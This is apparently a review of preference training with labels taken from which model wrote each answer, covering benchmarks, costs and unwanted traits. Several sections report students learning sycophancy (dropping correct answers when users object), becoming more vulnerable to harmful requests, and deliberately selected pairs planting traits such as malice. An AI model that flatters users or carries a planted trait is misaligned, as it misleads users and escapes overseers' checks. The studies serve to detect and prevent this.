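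Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the student worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues think this kind of likelihood displacement is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the student's, because the student then learns to avoid good answers. A developer who uses answers from two excellent models could therefore end up with a worse student than one who uses answers from two mediocre models.

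### A theorem about two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each input is a random list of $d$ numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary it falls. A model is a direction in the same $d$-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the one that determines the correct labels. Accuracy is 80% at 36 degrees and falls to 50%, the same as random guessing, at 90 degrees.

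Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the more accurate teacher's label, using a loss without a sigmoid. When the teachers agree, the pair has no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the update moves the student along $u_c - u_r$, where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the directions of the more and less accurate teachers, each scaled to length one. This difference points partly towards the truth however inaccurate both teachers are, as long as one is more accurate than the other.

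It also contains the teachers' mistakes, so the theorem needs a condition. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a model and the truth, and let $e$ be the part of the model's direction at right angles to the truth, which is its error. The subscript 0 stands for the student. A small step helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle.$$

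The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The right side is large when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does, so that training reinforces those errors. For instance, if a student already writes too much and the larger model is wordier than the smaller one, training on the pairs will make the student even wordier.

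When $d$ is large, random errors are almost perpendicular and the right side is close to zero. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would help. But real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably not random.

The theorem also guarantees only a small gain. If all the errors in this example are uncorrelated, the best accuracy the student can reach is about 80.2%. If training continues forever, the student eventually points along $u_c - u_r$ and its accuracy falls to 57%, below both teachers. So the theorem explains how two weak teachers can help a stronger student and why stopping early matters, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points.

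### SmolLM3 and anchored preference optimisation

SmolLM3 is a 3-billion-parameter model that can either answer directly or write out its reasoning first. According to Hugging Face's announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), the developers used the Tülu 3 preference data with its GPT-4o labels for direct answers. For reasoning, they generated new pairs and always marked Qwen3-32B's response as preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's.

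They trained on both parts with anchored preference optimisation (APO), a variant of DPO from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024). DPO doesn't control whether each answer becomes more or less likely, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that the right direction depends on the student. If the chosen answers are worth 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, a student that already writes answers worth 9 shouldn't learn to produce either.

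APO therefore comes in versions that fix the direction of each change. The one called APO-zero has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\,\sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_r)\big),$$

where $g$ is the same log-ratio as in DPO. The first term always pushes the chosen answer's probability up, and the second always pushes the rejected answer's down. Each push is strongest when the answer's probability is the same as in the reference model. By the time $\beta g$ reaches 3 in either direction, the push has less than a fifth of its original strength, which keeps the student from drifting too far. APO-down, by contrast, lowers the probabilities of both answers and that of the rejected one by more, for students that are already better than the chosen answers.

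APO-zero suits SmolLM3's reasoning pairs because a 32-billion-parameter model almost certainly reasons better than a 3-billion-parameter student. It might also have helped with the two harmful Qwen 2.5 pairings by stopping the chosen answers from becoming less likely, but it would still have made rejected answers that were better than the student's own less likely. Geng and colleagues didn't test it; they tried only DPO and another variant, SimPO.

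Hugging Face reports that APO beat DPO in internal tests and that preference training improved mathematics, science, code, chat and instruction following, but its announcement gives no figures. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a reader's summary of the company's later, longer account, reports a gain of 15 to 20 points on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. This gain can't be credited to source labels, because GPT-4o had labelled a large part of the data.

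Performance on long documents got worse. The developers traced this mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training, although the preference data also contained nothing longer than 24,000 tokens. They fixed the problem by taking a weighted average of the model's parameters (90%) and those of an earlier checkpoint (10%).

### What Olmo 3 adds

The Allen Institute for AI used the same pair of Qwen3 models for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the developers made 200,000 pairs and labelled all of them by model size. As a control, they also fine-tuned a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on the chosen answers alone.

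| Olmo 3 Think 7B, development version | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| Imitating the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Training on the chosen answers alone lowered the Olmo student's score by 5.8 points, while training on both chosen and rejected answers raised it by 2.6. This is stronger evidence for learning from comparisons than in the code and chat experiments, where imitation produced most of the improvement. The student had already trained on over two million reasoning examples from strong models, so it probably had little left to gain from copying more. Training on the pairs did lower its IFEval score by 4.5 points. Most of the overall benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The final score on the same ten benchmarks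 was 74.1 with DPO first and 71.9 without it, though these figures come from single runs.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers directly, the developers combined size-ordered pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Their first judged dataset used a better judge and better answers than the previous generation's dataset, but it produced a worse model. They concluded that all the answers had become too good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected. They then made sure that every prompt had answers from weak models and used the worst answer as the rejected one, and the new data beat the old data. The size-ordered and judged pairs improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

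The chosen answers in both kinds of pair tended to be longer than the rejected ones, so the developers dropped chat and multi-turn pairs in which the two answers differed by more than 100 tokens. Models trained on the filtered data gave shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics tests that reward long working. After reinforcement learning, however, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on filtered data outperformed the one trained on unfiltered data. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the fixed amount of text it can write during that stage.

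Over the whole preference stage, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B rose from 65.1 to 79.6 on MATH and from 21.8 to 43.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Such results show that developers can build a competitive model without people comparing the answers in its preference pairs. They are weak evidence about the source labels themselves, because the developers also used GPT-4.1's verdicts, multi-turn conversations and a length filter. They also tuned the learning rate, the amount of data and the mix of prompts, and chose the final checkpoint partly by trying it out. Surprisingly, adding more coding prompts lowered the scores on code.

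Geng and Lambert report that one fine-tuned model can score lower than another and still be much better after both go through DPO, so the value of a preference dataset depends on the training that preceded it. They also list problems that didn't show up in benchmarks, such as models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. A production report's controls, like the imitation test for Olmo 3 Think, are therefore better evidence than its headline scores. Neither SmolLM3 nor Olmo 3 had a control with human labels.

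### Where single pairs fell short

In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues reported much weaker results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with the preference data for OLMo-2-1B, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of one larger and one smaller model, then trained several students with a version of DPO that corrects for length.

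The table shows the change in average score, in points, across four benchmarks for OLMo-2-1B-SFT and seven for the other models. The five single pairs come from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

| Student | Original judged data | Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | Average of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
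| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Curci and colleagues argue that a single pair of models makes the labels too easy to predict from style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who looked only for bullet points, and guessed when both answers or neither had them, would pick the chosen answer 75% of the time. In general, the accuracy is

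$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. The same formula applies to correctness. If the larger model is right 70% of the time and the smaller one 50%, correctness predicts the label only 60% of the time, so bullet points are the better clue. As with other systematic errors, more data doesn't help. With many models, the same one can write the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another, and some of these habits cancel out.

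The measurements fit this account. Students learned to tell chosen from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more accurately on single-pair data than on the original data, yet improved less on benchmarks. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had no bias towards length and still gave small gains. But on school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and answer markers, could tell apart the answers of the two models in one OLMo 2 pair quite well, and those of another pair of models perfectly.

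Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that style caused the poor results. Instead, they used more models, sorting nine into three tiers by benchmark score. They drew each pair from two different tiers and preferred the answer from the higher tier. This improved on the average single pair of models for three of the four students, but remained well below the judged data for all four. It only partly tested their theory, because top-tier models still wrote only chosen answers, bottom-tier models still wrote only rejected ones, and the quality of the answers also changed.

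D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had tried a more direct way to reduce irrelevant differences. They had GPT-4-turbo lightly revise the student's answer and used the revision as the chosen answer. Training on these pairs produced a better student than training on pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote its answer from scratch, although GPT-4-turbo's text was the chosen answer in both cases.

Geng and colleagues found a much larger benefit than Curci and colleagues, and the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the difference. Both groups tested instruction following, truthfulness, school mathematics and harder mathematics. On these four, training on source-labelled pairs raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT by an average of 6.1 points for Geng and colleagues, while OLMo-2-1B-SFT lost an average of 0.1 points for Curci and colleagues. Earlier preference training can't be the main reason either, since neither student model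 had gone through it.

Training settings may explain part of the difference. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data needed lower learning rates than the original data, but their first experiments, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, hadn't tried rates that low, so some of the losses in that column may be overstated. The direction of the length bias also differed. In the best dataset from Geng and colleagues, the rejected answers were slightly longer on average, possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. This made length a less useful shortcut during training.

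The remaining differences are the size of the student and the choice of models. Curci and colleagues never used Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pair that had worked best before. Their closest match to the main students in the earlier study was OLMo-2-1B-SFT, which had only one billion parameters. Their 7- and 8-billion-parameter students were released chat models, which gained less than two points even from the judged data.

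## Tests for unwanted traits that students pick up from the pairs

The benchmarks in these comparisons mostly measure knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following. A source label rewards every difference between the two models, including unwanted habits that these benchmarks don't measure. If nobody reads the pairs, the developer may find such a habit only by testing the finished student for it.

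### Giving in when the user objects

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophantic agreement in models trained with Olmo 3's preference data. A model shows sycophantic agreement when it drops a correct answer because the user objects. The model first answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The user then sent one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again.", and the model had to reply with a single letter. All 49 models in the study could answer each of the 1,000 questions correctly, so any change replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The main measure is the share of answers that changed, averaged over the 11 challenges. A separate set of six challenges named a particular wrong option.

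| Student and preference data | Gave in, no option named | Gave in, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B before DPO | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| Full Olmo 3 data | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| Judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same two models, order swapped | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B before DPO | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Its own judged data | 7.0% | 61.2% |
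| Same prompts, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0% | 59.7% |
| Full Olmo 3 data | 28.6% | 60.8% |

The preference stage more than doubled Olmo 3's rate, which was 33.0% after later reinforcement learning. Most of the rise came from the size-ordered pairs. Swapping their order reduced the rate to almost zero, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the two models caused the change. Results from Tülu 3 also support this conclusion, since its own judged data lowered the rate and Qwen3 answers to the same prompts raised it.

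The last column, where the user names a wrong option, complicates this. Olmo 3 gave in nearly every time, so its rate had no room to rise. Tülu 3's rate could have risen, but it fell by about 12 points with the Qwen3 pairs, much as it did with the judged data. Blank and colleagues say that the choice of challenge doesn't affect their findings, which isn't quite right for Tülu 3. The teachers' own behaviour may explain the difference. When the user doesn't name an option, Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. When the user does, they give in 54.0% and 59.1% of the time, so the labels could pass on little difference between the teachers in how often they give in.

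Some of the rise might also come from students getting better at following instructions, as models often do after preference training. Six of the 11 challenges tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge a mistake. The wording of the challenge mattered, since the student trained on the Qwen3 pairs never gave in to one challenge but gave in to another 97.5% of the time.

### Other teachers and other losses

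Blank and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on answers from other pairs of Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models. They tried to predict how often each student gives in from $\ln(s_c/s_r)$, where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected models give in. This predictor follows from the density-ratio result that DPO on source labels rewards an answer by how much more likely the chosen model is to write it than the rejected model is. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation between students.

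Most of that fit depends on Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never gives in and appears in six of the 16 pairs. For the other ten, the published rates give a fit of only about 18%. The prediction even has the wrong sign in one case. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, yet choosing the larger model's answers raised the student's rate to 24.5%, and choosing the smaller model's lowered it to 6.6%. In the OLMo 2 family, where the smaller model is more sycophantic, the student's sycophancy did depend on the teachers' sycophancy rather than their size. Testing the teachers beforehand is therefore useful mainly when their rates differ enormously.

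Changing the loss didn't help. Six other preference losses, including the APO-zero loss used for SmolLM3, gave rates from 32.4% to 44.5%. The highest figure, for APO-down, is unreliable because that student gave no readable letter in 49% of its second turns. Training only to imitate the chosen answers gave 21.3%, so a student can pick up part of the habit without comparing chosen and rejected answers.

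### Attempts to filter the habit out

Blank and colleagues found no individual pairs in Olmo 3's preference data that teach sycophancy, so the obvious remedy of deleting such pairs isn't available. About 4% of the data is multi-turn conversations. In those, they found 11 exchanges in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a right answer. They also had an AI judge, Sonnet 5, score how far each answer endorsed the user's opinion. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time, which means that, taken individually, these pairs usually favour correcting the user.

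Two automatic filters also failed:

- Probe-based data attribution looks for pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differ, inside the model, in the same direction as the student changed during DPO. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs had little effect. In the method's original tests, removing 30,000 had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.
- Logit-linear selection looks for pairs that a model would favour more if it had been told to behave in the unwanted way. The 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made students at most 3 points more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones did, and removing them didn't help.

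The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. The student gave in 14.3% of the time with 10,000 random size-ordered pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, and 33.0% with 100,000. Its ability to tell chosen answers from rejected ones grew similarly, so cutting the data enough to prevent sycophancy would probably lose much of the pairs' benefit.

Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, for instance by letting a judge pick answers from a large pool of models. They didn't build matched pairs to test this. The lower sycophancy rates with judged data are encouraging, but those datasets also differ in answer quality and in how the judge ranked the answers.

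### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

Source labels can also do badly when the training is meant to improve safety. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data. They then ran DPO with 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and varied how they made the pairs. They tested the students on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table averages the results over the six students.

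| How the pairs were made | Successful attacks | Range across students |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's human-preferred answer over the student's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's answer over the student's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the student's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Answers from six similar-sized models, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Dataset's original pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
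| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Student's own answers, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

For every student, attacks succeeded least often after training on pairs written entirely by the student. A second set of prompts, from Anthropic's harmlessness data, led to the same conclusion. However, the results table omits the students before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the mixed pairs damaged safety or just failed to improve it.

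The labelling rule seems to matter at least as much as the mixing of models, which Wang and colleagues blame. In their results, the largest gap is between the three methods that order each pair by its source and the four that use a reward model or human comparisons. The pool of 11 models mixes the most sources, yet it did far better than pairing GPT-4o with the student. Source labels may fail here because the students had already had some safety training. If a student's own answer is a sound refusal, always labelling it as the rejected answer trains the student away from refusing. Relabelling the GPT-4o pairs with the reward model would help separate the effects of mixing and labelling.

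A cruder measure counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. The three source-ordered methods also do worst on average by this measure, but the pool of 11 models does better than the student's own answers, with attack success rates of 36% and 54% respectively. The evidence that source labels fail is therefore stronger than the evidence for an advantage of single-model pairs, which depends more on the measure used.

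The evidence for surface cues is that the students and a simple classifier could easily tell the answers apart. When GPT-4o's answers were chosen over the student's own, the DPO loss dropped nearly to zero within a few steps, whereas it declined slowly on pairs the student had generated itself. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's with almost no overlap. Across all the datasets, students were safest when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately hard to tell apart. Attacks tended to succeed when the answers were very easy or very hard to tell apart, in the latter case perhaps because the labels contained little information about safety.

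This is consistent with a student that learned to recognise an author instead of learning what makes an answer safe, but Wang and colleagues couldn't identify the cue it used. Pairing human-preferred answers with a student's own had given 51% successful attacks, so they removed one difference between the two sets of answers at a time. Matching the average lengths gave 49%, stripping stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores gave 53%. With 100 test requests, the standard error of each figure is about 5 points, so none of these changes clearly helped.

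### Shortcuts in length and layout

Other studies found cues that are easier to name, such as length. In the pairs that Curci and colleagues built from two Gemma 2 models, the chosen answer was longer 87% of the time, by a median of 723 characters. In pairs that favored Qwen3-4B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's, the median difference was 510 characters, compared with 64 in the judged data.

Curci and colleagues trained a formatting classifier on mathematics answers, using 11 features that did not include length. For an OLMo 2 pair with almost no length bias, it still ranked a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time.

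A student can also become too brief. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used synthetic pairs to update a model's factual knowledge, with chosen answers in a short fixed format and longer rejected ones. On multiple-choice questions that asked for reasoning first, the model's answers shrank from 28 words to 15, because training it to avoid the long rejected answers also taught it not to give reasons. The proposed correction made answers too long. They averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last, often because the model repeated a sentence after it had answered. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that fixes for length bias in reward models also often overcorrect.

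### Traits hidden in ordinary-looking pairs

Length and layout are visible in the data, but a student can also pick up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it, which is called subliminal learning. In the usual demonstration, a teacher with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists develops the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) warns that deleting explicit mentions of a trait may not remove the signal.

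Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, produced a similar effect with real preference data. They used logit-linear selection, the method that had failed on Olmo 3's data, which gives each pair the score

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x, s)}{p(y_r \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y_c \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)}.$$

Here $p$ is the scoring model's probability and $s$ is an instruction that describes the trait, such as always agreeing with the user. A high score means that the instruction makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. From 740,000 pairs in the public Tulu 2.5 collection, they selected 25,000 with high scores for sycophancy and another 25,000 for malice. DPO on either set strengthened the trait more than DPO on random pairs did. Such pairs generally look unrelated to the trait, yet the effect appeared even in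 students from different model families than the scoring model.

Someone had to select those pairs deliberately, so the experiment is better evidence about sabotage than about ordinary practice. Blank and colleagues found the same effect on Tulu 2.5. They think selection failed on the size-ordered data because nearly all of it already carried the sycophancy signal.

Hu and colleagues also built a detector called SALVE, which keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an instruction that would make the model agree with the labels. It first adjusts a block of numbers that stands in for the instruction, then has the model put those numbers into words. From the malicious set, it recovered text including "Your sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others". For nearly every student, at least one of three runs produced an instruction from which an AI auditor could often guess the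 trait. Runs on random pairs almost never did. The detector's tests used only data built to carry a trait. SALVE may also find only the strongest signal in a dataset, and it sometimes invents details.

Judge labels can carry hidden traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote number sequences and a judge biased towards an animal ranked them. DPO on these rankings made the student favour cats or lions more, and DPO with the labels swapped made it favour them less, but the effect for pandas was slight. The rankings came from the judge's internal probabilities. When the judge had to pick an answer in words, as ordinary judges do, the effect was weaker and often went in the opposite direction.

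### Human and judge labels have biases too

A defender of source labels can reply that people and AI judges also reward length and flattery. That is true, but the sizes differ.

In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. This gap of under 2% is far smaller than the gap in the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs. AI judges favour longer answers more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its disagreements with the human choice and the shorter one in 171. A small average length gap can still coexist with a harmful preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with worse scores on safety-critical measures.

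*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested such biases more directly by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. AI judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. People do seem to like lists. In a sample of reward-model training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. The paper describes those labels as human, although some of the source datasets also used labels from models.

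Human labels can pass on unwanted traits even when people are indifferent to those traits on average. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's data in which people more often preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the evidence linking human preferences to sycophantic models is mostly observational.

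The fairest comparisons use the same students and the same test. In the Olmo 3 sycophancy study, judged pairs raised the rate of giving in by 8.6 points and size-ordered pairs raised it by 25.6. In the safety experiments, human labels led to about half as many successful attacks as source labels. In both cases, the answers differed as well as the labels, and the sycophancy study had no human-labelled arm. Source labels also vary more, because their biases depend on which two models the developer pairs.

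### What each check can catch

| Check | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train another student with the order swapped | Traits that come from the contrast between the two models | Traits that come from the prompts |
| Train on pairs written by one model | Reliance on clues to authorship | Biases of whatever ranks the answers |
| Predict the labels from length and layout alone | Simple style shortcuts | Cues outside the feature list |
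| Have people read a sample of pairs | Wrong labels and broken answers | Weak signals spread over the dataset |
| Test behaviour and safety before and after DPO | Harmful changes, whatever their cause | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |

Swapping the order within each pair is the clearest test of cause, but it also trains the student to prefer the worse writer. The swapped Olmo 3 student's accuracy on the full MMLU fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it ran out of space before answering. Blank and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using only questions that every student could answer.

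Style checks need to be run separately on each kind of prompt. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 70% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its chat answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, bold text does not predict the chosen answer overall, but within either kind a student can use it to pick the chosen answer 70% of the time. Curci and colleagues point out that a student can learn such a rule because it can tell which kind of prompt it has.

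A small human spot check is enough to estimate the label noise rate. If 20% of labels are wrong, 200 randomly chosen pairs give an estimate with a standard error of about 3 points. But if the errors cluster in a language that makes up 5% of the prompts, the sample will contain only about ten pairs in that language, so it is better to sample extra pairs from small groups. Reading more pairs wouldn't have revealed the sycophancy in Olmo 3's data, since the answers looked fine.

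That problem appeared only in tests of the finished student, and such tests have to target the right behaviour. In the safety experiments, the methods' average scores on five general benchmarks differed by at most two points for any student, while their attack rates differed by tens of points. The wording of a test also matters, because a developer who had tested Tülu 3 only with challenges that named a wrong option would have concluded that the Qwen3 pairs made it less sycophantic.

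## What each kind of label costs

A developer might accept these faults if source labels saved enough money. Source labels are free only in the sense that nobody pays to rank the two answers. Models still have to write the answers, whichever labels the developer uses. For $N$ prompts, a set of pairs costs

$$C = N\,(g_T + g_S + \ell),$$

where $g_T$ and $g_S$ are the costs of generating one teacher answer and one student answer, and $\ell$ is the cost of deciding which is better. Source labels set $\ell$ to zero and leave the rest of the bill unchanged.

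Labelling answers by the size of the model that wrote them saves the money that would be spent on annotation. Geng and colleagues estimate that having GPT-4o annotate the Tülu 3 data cost about \$10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or just under 4 cents a prompt. Other savings don't come from the labels. Their recipe also cut the computation for generating answers to about 6% of the original, but it did so by having a 3-billion-parameter model write the chosen answers, and the saving would have been the same with GPT-4o as the judge. Similarly, SODA trains faster than GAD because it avoids reinforcement learning, and the rejected answers that Cai and colleagues recommend take little computation to generate because small models write them.

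### Prices for people and models

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs \$1 or more, sometimes over \$10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The Tülu 3 figure is higher than Lambert's price for an AI label, presumably because GPT-4o scored several answers to each prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on building reward models, gives a looser estimate that AI labels are often 10 to 100 times cheaper than human ones.

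The price of a human label depends mostly on who does the labeling. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), annotators earned about €15 an hour and were expected to compare six pairs of programs an hour, with written reasons, or about €2.50 a pair. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 judgements of legal work from 51 lawyers and valued their time at \$48,500, or about \$16 a judgement. About half of the judgements were comparisons and the rest were scores.

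A low price per label can be misleading if many of the labels are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Their labels cost \$41 per 100 examples, but discarding the work of 23 of the 41 workers raised the cost to \$93 per 100 usable examples. Students recruited locally cost \$69 per 100 and were more accurate.

Prices for model labels vary even more than prices for human labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimated that labelling one example would cost at most a quarter of a cent with a self-hosted model and about 36 cents with GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial model. Three crowdworkers together cost 41 pence per example, so GPT-5.2 Pro would have saved little.

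### Five ways to label PLaD's summaries

*PLaD* built its summarisation pairs from about 56,000 Reddit posts. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, worked out what it cost to label pairs of summaries from the same source. Their judge read an average of 830 tokens (its instructions, the post and both summaries) and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning. It did this twice, with the summaries in the opposite order the second time, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written, so the price of a label in cents was

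$$2 \times (0.830 \times 3 + 0.061 \times 6) \approx 5.7.$$

The estimated price of a human label is based on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words. A post and two summaries averaged 304 words, which comes to about 67 cents per label. This leaves out the cost of training and supervising the annotators.

The table applies these and other prices to PLaD's prompts. The self-hosted rows assume a price of 25 cents per million tokens, the top of the range in the sentiment study, and about 400 tokens of reward model input per summary.

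| Label | Cost per pair | Cost of ordering 56,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Nothing | Nothing |
| Reward model, self-hosted | \$0.0002 | \$11 |
| Judge, self-hosted | \$0.0004 | \$25 |
| Judge, Lambert's 2026 price | Under \$0.01 | Under \$560 |
| Judge, GPT-4 at 2023 prices | \$0.057 | \$3,200 |
| Crowdworker | \$0.67 to \$1 | \$37,500 to \$56,000 |
| Expert | \$10 | \$560,000 |

Every row also requires generating the summaries. PLaD's teacher and student were small enough to self-host, and each answer took roughly 400 input and output tokens, so generating all the pairs would cost about another \$11. A developer would spend about \$11 in total with source labels and \$22 with a reward model, so the saving is trivial at this scale.

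Generation costs matter more with an expensive teacher. At GPT-5.2 Pro's prices, the teacher's summaries would cost about \$750. If the answers were 1,000 tokens long, as they might be in chat, they would cost more than \$9,000, and a developer who used source labels would still have to pay for them. Longer answers also cost more to judge, but most of a judge's tokens are input, and providers charge much less for input than for output.

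Human labels are also slow to collect. At one to two minutes each, 56,000 comparisons would take 930 to 1,870 hours of work, whereas a judge can process many pairs at once. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract with a data company as costing about \$500,000 and delivering weekly batches over six weeks. Developers often throw out much of the early batches while they and the company sort out the instructions. They may also have to book annotators for mathematics or code weeks ahead.

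These delays recur with each round of human labels. Developers often collect the labels in rounds because preference training tends to work best on answers from a recent version of the model. Llama 2, for example, used 14 rounds. With source labels or a judge, a new round takes little more than generating the new answers.

### How falling model prices change the choice

Human labour costs about the same as it did a few years ago, but the price of a judge label fell from about 6 cents in 2023 to under a cent in 2026. PLaD described both human annotation and labelling with the best models as "prohibitively expensive" at large scale. That is still a fair description of human annotation, but no longer of most judges.

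This weakens the financial case for source labels. A judge could check every pair in PLaD's summarisation data for less than \$560. If it disagreed with 35% of the source labels, as the reward model did, each reversed label would cost less than 3 cents. The money would still be wasted if the new labels didn't produce a better student, and they didn't when Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best small dataset. But at that price, a developer can afford to train one student on each set of labels and compare them.

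The price of a given level of quality has fallen, but this doesn't help developers who always want the most capable judge. Using token counts from 2023, labeling PLaD's pairs with GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about \$3,100, almost as much as with GPT-4. The actual cost would probably be higher, because newer models tend to write far more than 61 tokens of reasoning.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

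In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether labels from an AI judge produce much worse models than human labels do. They took three sets of pairs that people had already labelled, covering summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and had Google's PaLM 2 label the same pairs, so only the labels differed. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a small model with each reward model.

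| Measure, all judged by people | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the answer from the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Adjusting for answer length lowered these figures to 47% and 50%.

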